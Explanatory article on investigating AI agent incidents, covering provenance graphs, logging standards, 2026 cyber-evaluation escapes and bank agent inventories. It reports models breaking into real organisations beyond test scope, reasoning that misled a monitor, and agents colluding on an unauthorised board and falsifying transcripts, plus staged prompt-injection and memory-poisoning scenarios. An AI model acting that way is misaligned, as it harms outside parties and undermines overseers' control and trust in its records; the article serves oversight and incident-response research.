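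Formally, the graph of a system *S* is

*B*ₛ = (*A*, *V*, *E*, α),

where *A* is the set of agents, *V* the nodes of both layers, *E* the directed edges and α a function that attaches attributes to nodes and edges. There are 20 types of edge in four families:

| Family | What the edges connect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural dependency | An agent and its parts | `has_prompt`, `uses_model`, `loads_tool` |
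| Runtime evolution | One step of a run and a later one | `flows_to`, `influences`, `emits` |
| Cross-layer binding | A step of a run and a lasting part | `reads_from`, `invokes`, `writes_to` |
| Cross-agent propagation | One agent and another | `sends_to`, `delegates_to`, `shares_memory_with` |

The attributes record the facts an investigator needs to judge a path, such as where a piece of text came from, how much the company trusts that source, whether the user confirmed an action, and what the action changed.

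Agent-BOM joins a static layer, recovered from code and configuration files, to a description observed at runtime. The software extracts the static layer before the run or as the agent starts, so if an MCP server later changes a tool, the tool's node may still describe the old version.

### Tracing a wrong note in four steps

On Monday 1 June, the employee asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail. A colleague in finance has written that the Drafts folder can be deleted once the audit is finished. The assistant saves a note to its memory, "The Drafts folder can be deleted", and leaves out the condition about the audit. A week later, the employee asks the assistant to free up space on the shared drive. It reads the note and deletes the folder while the audit is still running.

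In simplified form, the graph has two chains that meet at the note:

- **1 June:** email → context → reasoning → decision → save the note
- **8 June:** request → goal → context, including the note → reasoning → decision → `delete_folder` → folder gone

An audit of the graph has four steps.

To locate the entry, the program looks for a node or edge that appears abnormal or dangerous, which here is the call to `delete_folder`. This audit entry is where the investigation starts, but the paper also uses "entry" in the first of the six questions to mean where the problem came in.

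The program traces backward from the deletion, through the decision and the reasoning, to the context of 8 June. That context had two sources, the employee's request and the note. The program follows the note back to the action that saved it on 1 June, and then to the colleague's email.

An implementation of this step has to account for the direction of the edges. The `writes_to` edge runs from the saving action to the note, and the `reads_from` edge runs from the later context to the same note, so a program that followed only incoming edges would stop at the context of 8 June and never find the email. Each note also needs its own node. If the whole memory were a single node, the trace would lead back to everything the assistant had ever saved.

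**Trace forward.** The program then follows the effects of the call. The observation after it confirms that the folder is gone. Tracing forward from the note as well would show whether any other session used it, which the company would want to know before deleting the note.

Finally, the program compares the path's attributes with a rule. Under the rule for tool misuse, it reports a violation if a tool call had high-risk arguments, was influenced by untrusted material, and had effects beyond the intended task.

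The trace answers all six questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Entry | The colleague's email |
| Evolution | The assistant dropped the condition about the audit |
| Persistence | The note stayed in memory for a week |
| Spread | The graph has no path to another agent |
| Trigger | A request to free up space, with the note in the context |
| Impact | The assistant deleted a folder that the auditors needed |

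The rule does less well. Its first condition holds because deleting a folder is high-risk. The second depends on how the company labels internal mail. If the company labels a colleague's email as trusted, the program reports nothing, even though the graph contains the whole path. If it labels all mail as untrusted, the program may report tool misuse when there was no attack. The third condition is debatable because the employee did ask for more space.

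The assistant simply made a mistake in taking a note. Li and colleagues designed the rules for security risks, and they say Agent-BOM isn't meant to prove that each step of a model's reasoning was correct. An investigator would use the graph to see which email to read, then find the mistake by comparing that email with the note.

### The test on OpenClaw

Li and colleagues built a plug-in for OpenClaw, an agent that can read local files, save memories, run tools and skills, send email and communicate with other agents. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenClaw's ordinary logs were not enough to build the graph, so they added recording points inside OpenClaw to capture how it assembled the model's context and prompts, and how the model's output affected later steps.

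The researchers had written one rule for each of the ten risks on OWASP's list for agents. They then staged four scenarios, based on attacks from earlier research, that together covered all ten risks.

| Scenario | Risks | What the graph connected |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful note enters memory and a later session acts on it | Memory poisoning, tool misuse | The outside text, the note and the deletion of the agent's workspace |
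| An add-on has a hidden function | Supply chain, unexpected code execution | The add-on, the ordinary request that set it off and the data it sent out |
| Someone alters a message between agents | Goal hijacking, insecure communication, cascading failure | The original task, the altered message and the changed tasks of two agents |
| One agent falsely claims authority | Rogue agent, trust exploitation, privilege abuse | The first agent's instructions, the second agent's memory and an email the user never confirmed |

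According to the paper, the audits reconstructed all four chains and identified all ten risks. This shows that one graph format can represent quite different incidents, including those that span multiple sessions or agents. This is a strength because many tracing tools treat each run separately.

The results don't show how reliable the method is. The paper gives no error rate, and none of the four scenarios was a harmless run, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Four successes are also little evidence of reliability, because a method that worked only half the time would still succeed in all four scenarios about once in 16 attempts. The paper also doesn't report how long an audit takes, how much storage the graphs need or how much the plug-in slows the agent down.

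The same team also chose the scenarios, planted the attacks, wrote the rules and ran the audits, so it knew the answers in advance. In the scenario with the altered message, the record already marked the message as failing an integrity check and its channel as unauthenticated, so much of the detection had happened before the audit began. The audit of the add-on found that its code contradicted its description, but the paper doesn't explain how the software detected this.

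Some rules also leave a lot to judgement because they refer to "semantic deviation" from the user's request or to "dangerous" content without defining a test for either. Two auditors with the same graph might reach different verdicts, and the paper doesn't measure how often they would agree.

### What Agent-BOM was compared with

Li and colleagues compared Agent-BOM with nine families of records, including SBOMs, AI-BOMs, logs, traces and several kinds of provenance graph (a record of what each result came from). They rated each on the six questions and gave Agent-BOM full marks on all six. Of the 54 ratings for the other nine families, three were full marks, 38 were partial marks and 13 were no marks.

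The researchers derived the six questions, designed Agent-BOM to answer them and did the scoring themselves, much as AgentRiskBOM's designers did for their own format. They rated families of records and didn't run any rival tool on the four scenarios.

The most useful comparison would have been with an investigator who had only OpenClaw's ordinary transcripts. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a separate forensic study of OpenClaw, reports that investigators can often trace an action through the session transcript back to the user's request. It classifies actions as directly instructed by the user, derived by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent on its own, or unclassifiable. The deletion of the Drafts folder would probably count as derived from an ambiguous instruction.

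In that case, an investigator could search the memory for "Drafts", find the note, and then search the transcripts for the moment the assistant saved it. For one assistant and two sessions, this might take a few minutes. A graph should help more when a company has hundreds of agents that share memories and delegate work. But Li and colleagues name long-term memory and multi-agent systems among the hardest cases, and say that Agent-BOM needs further work to scale to them. *AgentTrails* (2026), which rebuilds dependency graphs from agents' logs, similarly hasn't assessed very long traces, and it notes that the field has no benchmarks with known correct answers for judging the quality of such graphs.

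A better test would give the same incidents to two groups of investigators, one with transcripts and one with graphs, and would include some runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Agent-BOM puts a reasoning node between the context and the decision. That node's content usually comes from text the model writes as it works through a task, and this text may leave out what influenced the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. Newer models may differ, but if the office assistant's reasoning on 8 June doesn't mention the note, that is only weak evidence that the note did not influence it.

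*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a stricter graph for investigating agents. It stores an agent's account of its own reasoning as a document with no causal edges, so no path can depend on it. For the deleted folder, the path would run from the email through a model call, the note and a second model call to the deletion. An investigator would still find the email, and could use the agent's account as a lead but not as proof. This seems the safer design for any investigation that could end in blame or a lawsuit.

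An agent's account of what it did is easier to check than its account of why. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the tool calls an agent reports with those a separate program intercepts. A call that appears only in the agent's report is fabricated, and one that appears only in the intercepted data is hidden. Fabricated and hidden calls correspond to the reflexion model's absences and divergences, respectively, with the agent's report in place of the engineer's sketch.

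Even without reasoning nodes, the graph shows only that the note was in the context when the assistant deleted the Drafts folder. The assistant might have deleted the folder anyway because it was old and large. To find out, an investigator could repeat the session of 8 June in a sandbox, 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the assistant deleted the folder 18 times with the note and twice without, the note was very probably the cause. If the counts were 18 and 17, the note made little difference, although the graph would look the same. The investigator needs repeated runs because a model can act differently on identical inputs. For the same reason, the forensic study of OpenClaw warns that even complete inputs can't guarantee a unique explanation.

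### What investigators need

A rerun requires much more than a graph. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need, drawing on methods from fields such as aviation. They divide the causes of incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data, its system prompt or the code that connects the model to its tools.
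- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as a vague request, excessive tool access or a prompt injection.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The assistant's note was a cognitive error because the assistant misread a conditional statement. The vague request to free up space was a contextual factor, and the missing approval gate on `delete_folder` was a system factor. Each has a different fix, and adding the gate would probably be the most dependable.

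To identify such causes, the framework lists 18 kinds of information in three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, external text, reasoning traces, actions, timestamps |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, model version, temperature, random seed, access to the model |
| Tool information | Version, permitted actions, credentials required, stored data, errors |

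Agent-BOM covers much of the first and third categories. The attributes in the paper don't include the temperature or the random seed, which affect how much a model's output varies. A graph also can't provide access to the model. Li and colleagues say that Agent-BOM shouldn't replace the raw logs.

Ezell and colleagues say an incident report should include the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete log, the change logs and details such as how the agent obtained a credential, and would hand them over if an investigator asked.

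The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft has fixed, illustrates why the extra material matters. Researchers showed that a malicious email could lead Copilot to reveal private data. The public advisories describe the entry point and the impact, but Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from them whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden commands as untrusted or had recognised this and followed them anyway. They would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the change log for Microsoft's repair. The framework is untested, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

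An investigation can also fail because records are deleted on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, kept none for some business customers. Under a 30-day rule, the record of 1 June would last for 23 days after the folder disappeared. If the assistant had used the note five weeks after saving it, the record would be gone, and nobody could trace the note to the email. A company whose agents have long-term memory should therefore keep the record of how each note arose for at least as long as the agent keeps the note.

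### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Many companies will rely on whatever their existing monitoring tools collect. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises this data, and its conventions for AI agents are the closest thing to a common format. Each trace is a tree of timed operations called spans. The top span covers the agent's whole task, and the spans below it cover each model call and tool use, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. VS Code Copilot already produces these traces, and Claude Code supports them in beta.

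By default, the trace leaves out most of what an investigator wants. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording a tool's name and description and an identifier for each call. The arguments and the result are optional extras that someone has to turn on, as are the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, because they may be sensitive and very large. For the deletion on 8 June, the difference would look like this:

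| Question | Default trace | Trace with content |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool ran, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| Which folder did it delete? | No | Yes |
| What did the employee ask for? | No | Yes |
| Was the note in the context? | No | Yes |
| Where did the note come from? | No | Only with the trace of 1 June |
| Did the employee confirm the deletion? | No standard field | No standard field |

The default trace contains even less than the log line at the start, which included the folder's name. Li and colleagues gave tracing partial marks on all six questions, but the right mark depends on this setting.

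The lack of a confirmation field is the most serious gap for anyone trying to establish whether an action was authorised. Neither the tool conventions nor OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had one as of April 2026. A company can add its own field, but investigators then have to learn each company's version. The conventions may still change. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), they had no official release as of 21 August and now also cover planning and memory operations. The memory operations could link the sessions of 1 and 8 June if they identify the particular note.

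The drawback of turning on full content is that the monitoring system then holds a copy of every email the assistant reads. For live products, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. Engineers could then look into slow responses without seeing anyone's mail, and an investigator could get access to the content after an incident.

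Nobody can recover content that the system never captured, so a company has to decide what to capture before anything goes wrong. The low auditability scores of the open-source agents in the AgentRiskBOM study suggest that many haven't done this. The records also have to survive the incident. Li and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with them, but an agent that can delete files on its own machine may be able to delete records stored there. The company should send the records to a system that the agent can't write to or delete from.

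## The 2026 AI tests whose isolation was not as described

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can carry out cyberattacks. They usually switch off the safeguards that would block such attacks in the released product, so the test environment has to keep the model away from real targets. In several of Anthropic's tests, the prompts told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company reported a fourth incident in September.

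### How the description came to be wrong

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information, called the flag. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several AI companies, built the environments, and Anthropic's prompt contained the statement about internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the environment was online. In their accounts, neither company explains what the misunderstanding was.

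Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests and usually has to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions and agree them with the customer. This plan suggests that the companies had no shared record of which environments were online, or that nobody checked the record against the network.

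Other Irregular customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had reached the internet from an Irregular test after being told they had no access. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, a Meta model broke into a company during another Irregular test.

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work:

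| Model | Runs | What it did | How its written reasoning treated the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took user data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
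| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's systems | Simulated at first, then real, at which point it stopped |

### Who relied on the description

Anthropic's staff relied on the isolation when they ran the models without the usual safeguards. In its follow-up post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Staff monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most, automated systems reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

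The models' prompts contained the false statement from the start. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation, even when it described signs that the systems were real.

That reasoning could then mislead a monitor. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged about 1% of the actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. The monitor had relied on the model's account of the environment, much of which came from the prompt. Removing the reasoning wouldn't work in every case, because in the research model's transcript the monitor detected the harm only after the model had written about it. A simpler check would compare each network connection with a list of permitted destinations, without having to judge whether a target is real.

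### How Anthropic found the error

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations the day the review began and had identified three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed anything.

Six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500, were part of the three incidents. Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have found them, since a random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any. Testing the environment's connections would have been much more effective, because the route to the internet was presumably open in every run with that configuration, whether or not the model used it.

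The first review also missed an incident from January. It used AI agents to search transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, but some other transcripts also came from connected environments. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The review was meant to find a wrong description of the environments, and it relied partly on another wrong belief about which ones were online.

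Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the method, since a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time.

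### The models' own misconduct

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also misbehaved, showing both biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish the task). The company also admitted that it had been wrong to make strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

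To test for bias, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. This comparison doesn't fully separate the model's bias from the company's mistake, because the copies didn't see the false statement in the prompt.

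In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays. It dropped the original plan only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

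Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It already treated the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but evidence about permission did:

| Information added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

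Correcting the statement about internet access might therefore not have stopped Opus 4.7. It also needed to know which systems it was allowed to attack, and none of the four prompts set such limits. Irregular says the instructions in the Opus 4.7 exercise gave the target's name and internal addresses, but identifying a target doesn't prohibit attacks on other systems.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute correctly described the internet connection, which it had deliberately given agents so they could download tools. Its prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. OpenAI reports that the institute still identified 19 events that went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute considers it a possible cause that the prompt did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

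In a simulated version of the Claude incidents, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns against reading too much into these rates, partly because the models that called the environment simulated were right this time.

### What an accurate graph would have shown

None of the accounts includes a connection graph, so its likely value can only be inferred. For the Opus 4.7 exercise, the graph would have had a direct edge from the test environment to the internet, which is a divergence in the reflexion model.

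In the research model's exercise, the route to the internet ran indirectly through the machines that the model was supposed to attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 found the same route. A check for only a direct connection from the model's own machine could have missed it. A program that started at the model and followed every edge in a network graph would have found it, provided the graph was based on the actual network settings or a test. A graph based on the prompt would have contained the same mistake as the prompt. Anthropic says that careful validation of all internet access paths would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

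The comparison could also have revealed a missing safeguard. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then used a command meant to end the task. The command failed because Anthropic's testing software was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. Testing the command would have revealed the problem, but a graph that only listed the command would not have.

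Even a correct graph can become outdated during a run. The research model's target shut down after 24 hours, as scheduled, before the model had finished. The model then reached the internet while searching for it. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave the model an approved way to abandon a broken task, and the model always used it within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

A network graph would not have shown that the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Irregular attributes the overlap to human error, says that the real domain was not widely known, and notes that new domains can appear after a test is designed. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told The Record that these are three different explanations and that Irregular doesn't say which one applies. Irregular proposes repeating the name check before each run, which directly addresses only the third.

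The graph also would not have corrected the models' behaviour. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, but someone would have had to act on the graph and close the connection.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's incident was harder to reconstruct because so many agents took part. In July, agents in one of its cyber evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

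The agents all installed software through one internal service that was not designed to keep its users apart. An accurate graph would have shown this shared service. An analyst who treated every shared service as a possible channel would have seen that the agents were not isolated, but one who recorded only software downloads might have noticed nothing unusual. The graph could not have shown the previously unknown software flaw that the agents also exploited.

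Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set probably overrepresented the attackers. After the team questioned whether the set was complete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

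To check the transcripts for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A graph recorded during the run, as in Agent-BOM, would have stored these links between messages and actions. Without such a graph, the investigators had to reconstruct them and the approximate time of each action.

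Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, or about 90. All the cases the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden changes. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it.

There was so much data that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. METR found no instance of the agents lying, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

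### Criticism of the investigators' access

METR discloses the restrictions on its work. OpenAI set the dates and questions in scope, which excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's internal investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions.

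These limits cast little doubt on the main finding, since the shared channel left tens of thousands of messages as evidence. They matter more for claims about why the agents acted as they did, which rest on selected excerpts and AI-written summaries, and for events after 13 July, when the period in scope ended.

Anthropic offered METR broader terms for its own incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement still raised questions about independent oversight and transparency.

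Critics were harsher about Irregular, which published its own account. It did not say how many incidents there were, only that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Woodward told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reported the number and nature of its incidents, published detection times and committed to an independent review.

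### Testing boundaries against their descriptions

After the July incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for misconfigured environments. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Such a search can find a faulty connection only if a model used or mentioned it. Anthropic therefore also wants the isolation verified before every evaluation, internally and at outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should inspect the configuration for weaknesses and then have the model try to get out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second isolated environment. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution.

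The new guidance also tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong. But one instruction at the start may not be enough for a long run. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, a new monitor is meant to block the action and end the run.

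In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. A general ban makes the described isolation easier to check, because any outside connection is then an error. It also makes the tests less realistic, as Irregular has argued, though Semafor reports that Irregular has also cut off internet access for the models it tests.

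OpenAI made similar changes. It now halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that its frontier training runs have no live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment.

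Continual testing can catch changes that a single check before a run would miss, such as a connection that someone opens mid-run. But a failed escape attempt shows only that one model didn't find a way out that time. A more capable model might, so OpenAI will have to repeat the tests with each new model even if nobody changes the environment.

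## Agent inventories under bank model-risk rules: monitoring what agents can do

A company can repeat its tests after every change only if it knows which systems it has. Banks have long kept lists of their statistical models, which score borrowers, value assets and estimate possible losses. An error in one of these models can lead to bad loans or misstated accounts. The lists, called model inventories, typically record each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, business line and how much harm it could do. They also record whether the model has passed validation, a critical test of its design and results.

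### What US supervisors expect now

From 2011, the main US text on these inventories was SR 11-7, joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an inventory as "common industry practice". Under the guidance, an effective inventory should help a bank understand its models individually and together. The models' combined risk includes risk from dependencies among them and from shared data or assumptions. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

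A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the guidance, said the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have done so yet.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, gives examiners a more specific framework. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, following an executive order. Examiners may judge an agent by the consequences of a failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee it. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

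Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a bank's inventory may link an agent's permitted actions and data access to its owner, autonomy and monitoring. Possible risk factors include the scope of the agent's permissions and its interdependencies. An inventory with all this would be close to an architecture description, but the framework doesn't require banks to keep one.

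### An inventory that controls which agents run

A bank's inventory can have a complete entry for every agent and still miss the risks that come from the connections between them. Suppose one agent executes trades, another checks positions against the bank's limits, and a third uses the results of those checks when it retrieves internal data. If the trading agent starts producing wrong records, the other two will work from bad data, but their entries will still show that they passed their tests.

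Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose an inventory that records these connections and acts on them automatically. They call it "inventory as code", and it doubles as an access control, because an agent can't run unless its status in the inventory is Validated. The inventory operates in a cycle of four phases:

1. **Discovery.** A program scans the agents' configuration files after every edit and on a regular schedule. It records each agent's model and version, its tools, a hash of its prompt and the other agents it depends on.
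2. **Registration.** The program assigns the agent a risk tier and adds it to a dependency graph. If the agent depends on an unregistered system, a person has to review it.
3. **Validation.** The agent must pass tests before it runs outside development. Agents in Tier 1, the riskiest, face prompt-injection attacks and extreme values for tool arguments, and must supply at least 500 samples of their reasoning. Tier 3 agents need only a check of their outputs.
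4. **Monitoring.** The program changes an agent's status if its reasoning drifts, if an agent it depends on fails, or if the provider updates the underlying model.

The system enforces the status, but the status depends on configuration files that people write, so the inventory misses any tool that a remote server adds later. The proposal requires a log of every tool an agent uses, but it doesn't include a comparison of that log with the registered tools. Adding one would take little work and be useful, since any call to an unregistered tool is a discrepancy that the bank could act on immediately.

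The program does check prompts this way. It compares the running prompt's hash with the registered hash and suspends the agent if they differ. By default, it does this on every run for Tier 1 agents, but only daily for Tier 2 and weekly for Tier 3.

### Scoring autonomy and tools

The tier depends on a score, *R*, calculated from three inputs:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

Impact, *I*, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm that a wrong output could do. Autonomy, *A*, runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. *T* is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20:

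| What the tool does | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads external data | 1 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers | 5 |

The highest possible score is 38. Tier 1 starts at 28.5 and Tier 2 at 15.2, and anything lower is Tier 3.

This score adds up all the tools, so it needs a cap, whereas AgentRiskBOM's score counts only the most dangerous tool. One of the paper's invented agents indexes documents with 60 tools that only read internal data. The cap and the 0.6 and 0.4 weights lower its score from 32, close to the scores of the riskiest agents, to 9.2, which keeps it in Tier 3.

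But the cap doesn't distinguish many harmless tools from a few dangerous ones. The document indexer has a tool score of 20, while the agent that executes trades has only 13. A new tool for irreversible actions adds at most 2 points to *R*. Suppose a bank gives a wire-transfer tool to the data retriever, which has an autonomy of 2 and a tool score of 2. Even if the bank raises the agent's impact to the maximum of 10, *R* is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 7 = 14.8. An autonomy of 2 means actions go ahead unless a person intervenes in time, so this agent could send money irreversibly and still get the lightest tests. A bank using the score should add a rule that any tool for irreversible actions triggers stricter testing.

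### How a failure passes along the graph

In the dependency graph, an edge runs from one agent to another that uses its output or calls it as a tool. An agent's ancestors are all the agents from which a path leads to it. When some of them fail their tests or the program blocks them, the agent's composite score rises:

*Rᶜ* = *R* + 15 × (failed ancestors) + 5 × (blocked ancestors)

The three connected agents form the chain trading agent → limit monitor → data retriever. If the trading agent fails, the scores are as follows:

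| Agent | Own score, *R* | Added | Composite, *Rᶜ* | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2 | 0 | 35.2 | Failed |
| Limit monitor | 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 8 = 20.0 | 15 | 35.0 | Blocked |
| Data retriever | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 | 15 + 5 | 23.2 | Blocked |

The composite score helps staff decide which problems to look at first, but it doesn't determine which agents stop. The program blocks an agent that passed its own tests if any of its ancestors has failed or is blocked. The trading agent can therefore run with a score of 35.2 when every agent passes, whereas here the data retriever can't run with a score of 23.2. Even a new version of the retriever that passed all its tests would have to wait for the trading agent to pass. If only the retriever failed, the other two agents would keep running because neither depends on it.

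Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that a failure blocks everything downstream of it and nothing else. Every blocked agent has a failed or blocked ancestor, so in a graph without loops, tracing the blocked ancestors back eventually leads to a failed one. When agents form a loop, the method makes a separate copy of each agent for every round, up to a registered limit.

The proof covers only the declared edges. In the paper's example of 17 agents, the trading agent's failure blocks six others. If a developer had forgotten to declare that the limit monitor depends on the trading agent, four of those six would have kept running. A bank could use a tool such as AgentFlow to search the source code for undeclared edges.

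Blocking can also do harm. The six blocked agents include the limit monitor, a calculator of the bank's exposure to its trading partners, and an agent that warns when positions exceed their limits. The bank would lose these checks when its trading agent failed, while its existing positions could still lose money. The rule blocks agents regardless of how heavily they rely on the failed one or how much harm switching them off would do, so a bank would need a backup for such checks.

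The graph shows how failures spread between agents, but not how authority does. If the data retriever gained the wire-transfer tool, the limit monitor's score would not change, even though misleading text that reached the monitor could then pass to an agent that can move money. The reachability computation used for the office assistant could find this path if the bank ran it after every change.

### Comparing an agent's reasoning with a baseline

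To detect changes in behaviour, Narayanan and Nagaraj compare an agent's written reasoning in live use with its reasoning during validation. A program converts each piece of reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average of the embeddings from the validation runs is the agent's "Golden Path", *g*. These runs must cover the agent's normal work and unusual cases, and people must have marked the reasoning in at least 10% of them as acceptable.

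The program then averages the embeddings of the latest 100 live runs, *p*, and calculates the drift:

*D* = 1 − cos(*g*, *p*)

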